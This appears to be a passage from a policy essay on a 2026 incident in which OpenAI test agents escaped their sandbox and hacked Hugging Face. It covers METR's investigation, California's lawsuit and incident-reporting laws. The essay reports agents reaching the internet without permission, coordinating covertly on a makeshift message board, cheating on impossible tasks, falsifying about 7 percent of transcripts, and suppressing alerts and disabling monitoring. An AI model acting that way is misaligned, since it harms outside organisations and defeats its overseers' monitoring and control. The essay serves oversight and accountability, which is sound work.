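It is unclear whether OpenAI or Hugging Face discovered the attack first. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and they linked them to Hugging Face the next day. But the California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. If that is right, OpenAI's own monitoring missed the attack completely.

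An OpenAI team had seen earlier signs in late May, when an agent used an improvised message board and agents reached the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant these signs were, and the tests resumed. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

### What METR could and could not check

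OpenAI agreed on the investigation with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, on 29 July, ten days after the alert. METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

METR received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. It also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. At first OpenAI provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the main message board and supplied nearly 1,200 largely complete transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders, and concluded that the agents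 in its files accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Other overseers could use a similar check when someone else has assembled their files.

The investigation left out much of the evidence. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the signs in May and the evidence that the agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems. METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or planned fixes. It also could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR had earlier suggested that investigators cover both subjects, although The Decoder reports that METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

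Three people could not read all the material, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled them. A police board would not ask an officer under investigation to summarise the files, but METR had no practical alternative in the time available. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious cases and acknowledged that subtler ones would be harder to spot.

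OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. METR reported that no redactions removed information important to its conclusions, except those it noted. It also disclosed that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. METR stands by its findings, but Queensland's police overseer had a similar reason to avoid conflict.

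### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as Sol use software tools in reinforcement learning or testing. The July tests had no such monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because staff knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

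The most useful change may be a rule requiring staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. By contrast, delay helped the accused officer under the New York police department's 60-day cut-off.

OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run. METR did not assess these plans, so the public mostly has OpenAI's word that they work. There is some reason to doubt it, because OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

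### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards and had misled the public about its precautions. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards that followed the attack.

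The case has already made public that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which it could have used before it had any AI safety law. The penalty for unfair competition is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), about the value of the computing that METR used in six days. A court could instead count, for example, the number of people misled, and reach a far larger sum. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders may matter more than the penalties.

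The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its inquiry. The state could ask what it liked, but nearly seven weeks after serving a subpoena on 30 September, it complained that OpenAI had supplied little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. METR had no legal power, but by accepting limits on its questions it received 1,300 transcripts within 18 days of reaching its agreement. The comparison is imperfect because the state asked about many more incidents and OpenAI had more to lose by answering.

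### What developers must report

California, New York and the European Union each require developers to report some incidents, in addition to their duties to publish safety frameworks.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts** | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or certain dangerous deception by a model | Same definition as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
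| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **What becomes public** | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Annual reports from the new office | No general duty to publish reports |
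| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The American laws define catastrophic harm as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A government would almost certainly learn of a disaster that size without a report. An earlier version of California's bill was broader. The California Assembly's analysis lists late amendments that limited some categories to events that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

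The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI had to report it in California only if it met the legal test for deception. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They thought the last condition was the hardest to meet.

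KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains this more simply, saying that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That explanation seems too broad, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.

On 10 August a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR published its evidence of falsified transcripts 16 days later. That evidence strengthens the argument that the agents were deceptive, although METR found that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. The official may still have been right. But a developer should not have to settle hard questions about a model's deception before it knows whether to file a short report. Arnold and Llerena make the same objection, since a report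 is meant to give officials the facts they need to answer such questions.

The European rules might have covered more. The voluntary code that OpenAI signed sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. However, the AI Act applies to models on the European market, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack.

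Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are confidential, and they depend on the developer recognising the risk, which OpenAI's leaders did not do in June.

After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

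### Who can complain about an AI developer?

Employees are usually the people best placed to complain about an incident at an AI developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who warn the authorities or their own managers. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

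The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments removed contractors from it. An employee must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Someone on the OpenAI team that noticed odd messages in May might not have met that standard. European law gives contractors more protection, and the AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool.

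Users and outside researchers have a harder time reporting incidents. California and New York both let the public report critical safety incidents, but a user rarely knows whether a strange event meets the legal definition, and a victim may not know which company's model was responsible. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, yet OpenAI still had to disclose whose agents had broken in. Researchers who probe a model for flaws can also lose their accounts if the developer decides they have broken its terms of use.

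New York also requires reports to explain why the incident qualifies, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. That is reasonable for a developer with lawyers, but for members of the public it may work like Chicago's affidavit requirement and keep out useful warnings.

A better reporting form would ask people what they saw and let officials classify it, as New York's police oversight board does. Researchers who test in good faith and report privately should keep access to their accounts. Easier reporting would bring in more weak reports, as Ba predicted for Chicago, so the state offices would need enough staff to sort them.

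### Small reports and early deadlines

Reviewing small incidents together can reveal patterns that no single investigation would show. OpenAI had given its agents 898 tasks in the test that led to the attack, and its models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 were 22 percent of the total but made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many were probably impossible, and agents that could not succeed honestly looked for ways to cheat. The pattern pointed to a problem with the tasks, much as Merrick Bobb's review of shootings in Los Angeles pointed to a problem with how the sheriff's department assigned trainees.

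OpenAI found this pattern only after the attack. When it searched its old records, it also found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during an earlier training run. Researchers told METR that models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Agents from other companies have done so too. A regulator that received brief reports from all the large developers might have noticed the trend before any of them did, if it had staff who could recognise it.

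If California had required a short notice within 15 days whenever an agent got past a barrier meant to contain it, the observations in late May would have reached the state by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest broadly this approach, with a low threshold for simple reports and stricter conditions for detailed ones. The full account could come later, so that engineers could concentrate on fixing the problem first.

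To avoid a repeat of the Feliz case, an AI law could pause the regulator's legal deadlines while a developer is late in handing over records.

It should also require developers to preserve those records. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, the repair erased the agents' message board. Nothing suggests that anyone did this to hide evidence, and OpenAI could still date the first message to 12 May. But an investigator who arrived a week later would have found the system without the message board.

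### Who should hold the evidence?

OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, assembled the files and approved what METR could publish. It was generous within those limits, and twice invited the investigators back to look at more data. But the limits excluded what OpenAI knew in May and June, which is central to whether it was at fault. As in Northern Ireland, such gaps can damage trust in an investigation even if nobody has hidden anything.

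American aviation combines cooperation with compulsion better. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, decides what to investigate after a plane crash and can subpoena evidence. Airlines and manufacturers lend it technical staff but do not write its conclusions. The board looks for causes rather than assigning blame, and courts cannot admit its findings on cause as evidence in lawsuits for damages. An AI equivalent could have used OpenAI's engineers to explain the systems while choosing its own dates. Another agency could still have sued, using evidence it had gathered itself.

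Such a body would need people who could interpret the evidence, and METR's experience suggests it would also need models that were not involved in the incident. Serious harm to an outside organisation, or an agent gaining control of a developer's own systems, would be a sensible trigger for an investigation, which should not have to wait for a catastrophe.

### Will developers write less down?

AI developers could respond to a scandal by recording less, just as some police officers did less work when they came under scrutiny in a crisis. Developers might stop searching old transcripts for incidents, describe problems in vaguer terms, or route inquiries through lawyers to keep the results privileged.

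OpenAI's experience gives developers a reason not to disclose incidents. Its admission of more than 80 incidents now appears in the complaint against it, and Boone reports that the state also cites OpenAI's own research on how more capable models become harder to supervise. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. They also point out that if companies must report only when they carry out a risk assessment, they can avoid reporting by not doing one.

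There is little sign so far that the lawsuit has silenced developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. OpenAI was already leaving most of its incidents unpublished before the lawsuit, so fear of it cannot fully explain that choice. Scrutiny can also lead people to write more, as Seattle's longer police reports suggest, and developers need detailed records to improve their models. But the lawsuit is less than a month old, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether developers had left incidents unrecorded.

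The best reply to this objection is confidential, blame-free reporting. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though crimes and accidents do not qualify. This gives pilots a reason to report near misses that nobody else may have seen.

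An AI scheme could work similarly for incidents that harm nobody outside the company. The OpenAI employees who saw strange messages in May could have sent a short report to a body with no power to punish, and the company could have done the same. The regulator would be barred from using the report against them, but could act on evidence from elsewhere. Confidentiality would end once an outside organisation suffered harm. Hugging Face needed to know who had attacked it, and so did anyone else whose accounts the agents had used.

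Confidentiality has drawbacks. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so removing a company's name from a report may not conceal its identity. Confidentiality also removes the pressure of publicity, which seems to have influenced some officers in Chicago. A company might rush to report a reckless decision to gain protection for it. The protection should therefore cover honest mistakes and the employees who report them, but not a company that knowingly ignored a danger.

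Counting reports would be a poor test of the scheme because, as with police complaints, a rise could mean more incidents or more honest reporting. Auditors with direct access to developers' records could instead search a random sample for incidents, then check how many the developer had already reported. Suppose they find 50 incidents before the scheme starts, 20 of which the developer had reported, and 60 a year later, 45 of which it had reported. The number of incidents has risen, but so has the share reported, from 40 percent to 75 percent. If developers joined at different times, researchers could compare those in the scheme with those still waiting to join, as they did with Chicago's body cameras.

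This test would miss incidents that left no record, which are the ones the objection is about. Auditors could check for those by staging harmless breakouts without warning the staff who monitor the agents, then seeing whether anyone noticed, recorded and reported them. They should also track whether the same kind of failure happens again, because a confidential report is of little use if nobody fixes the problem.
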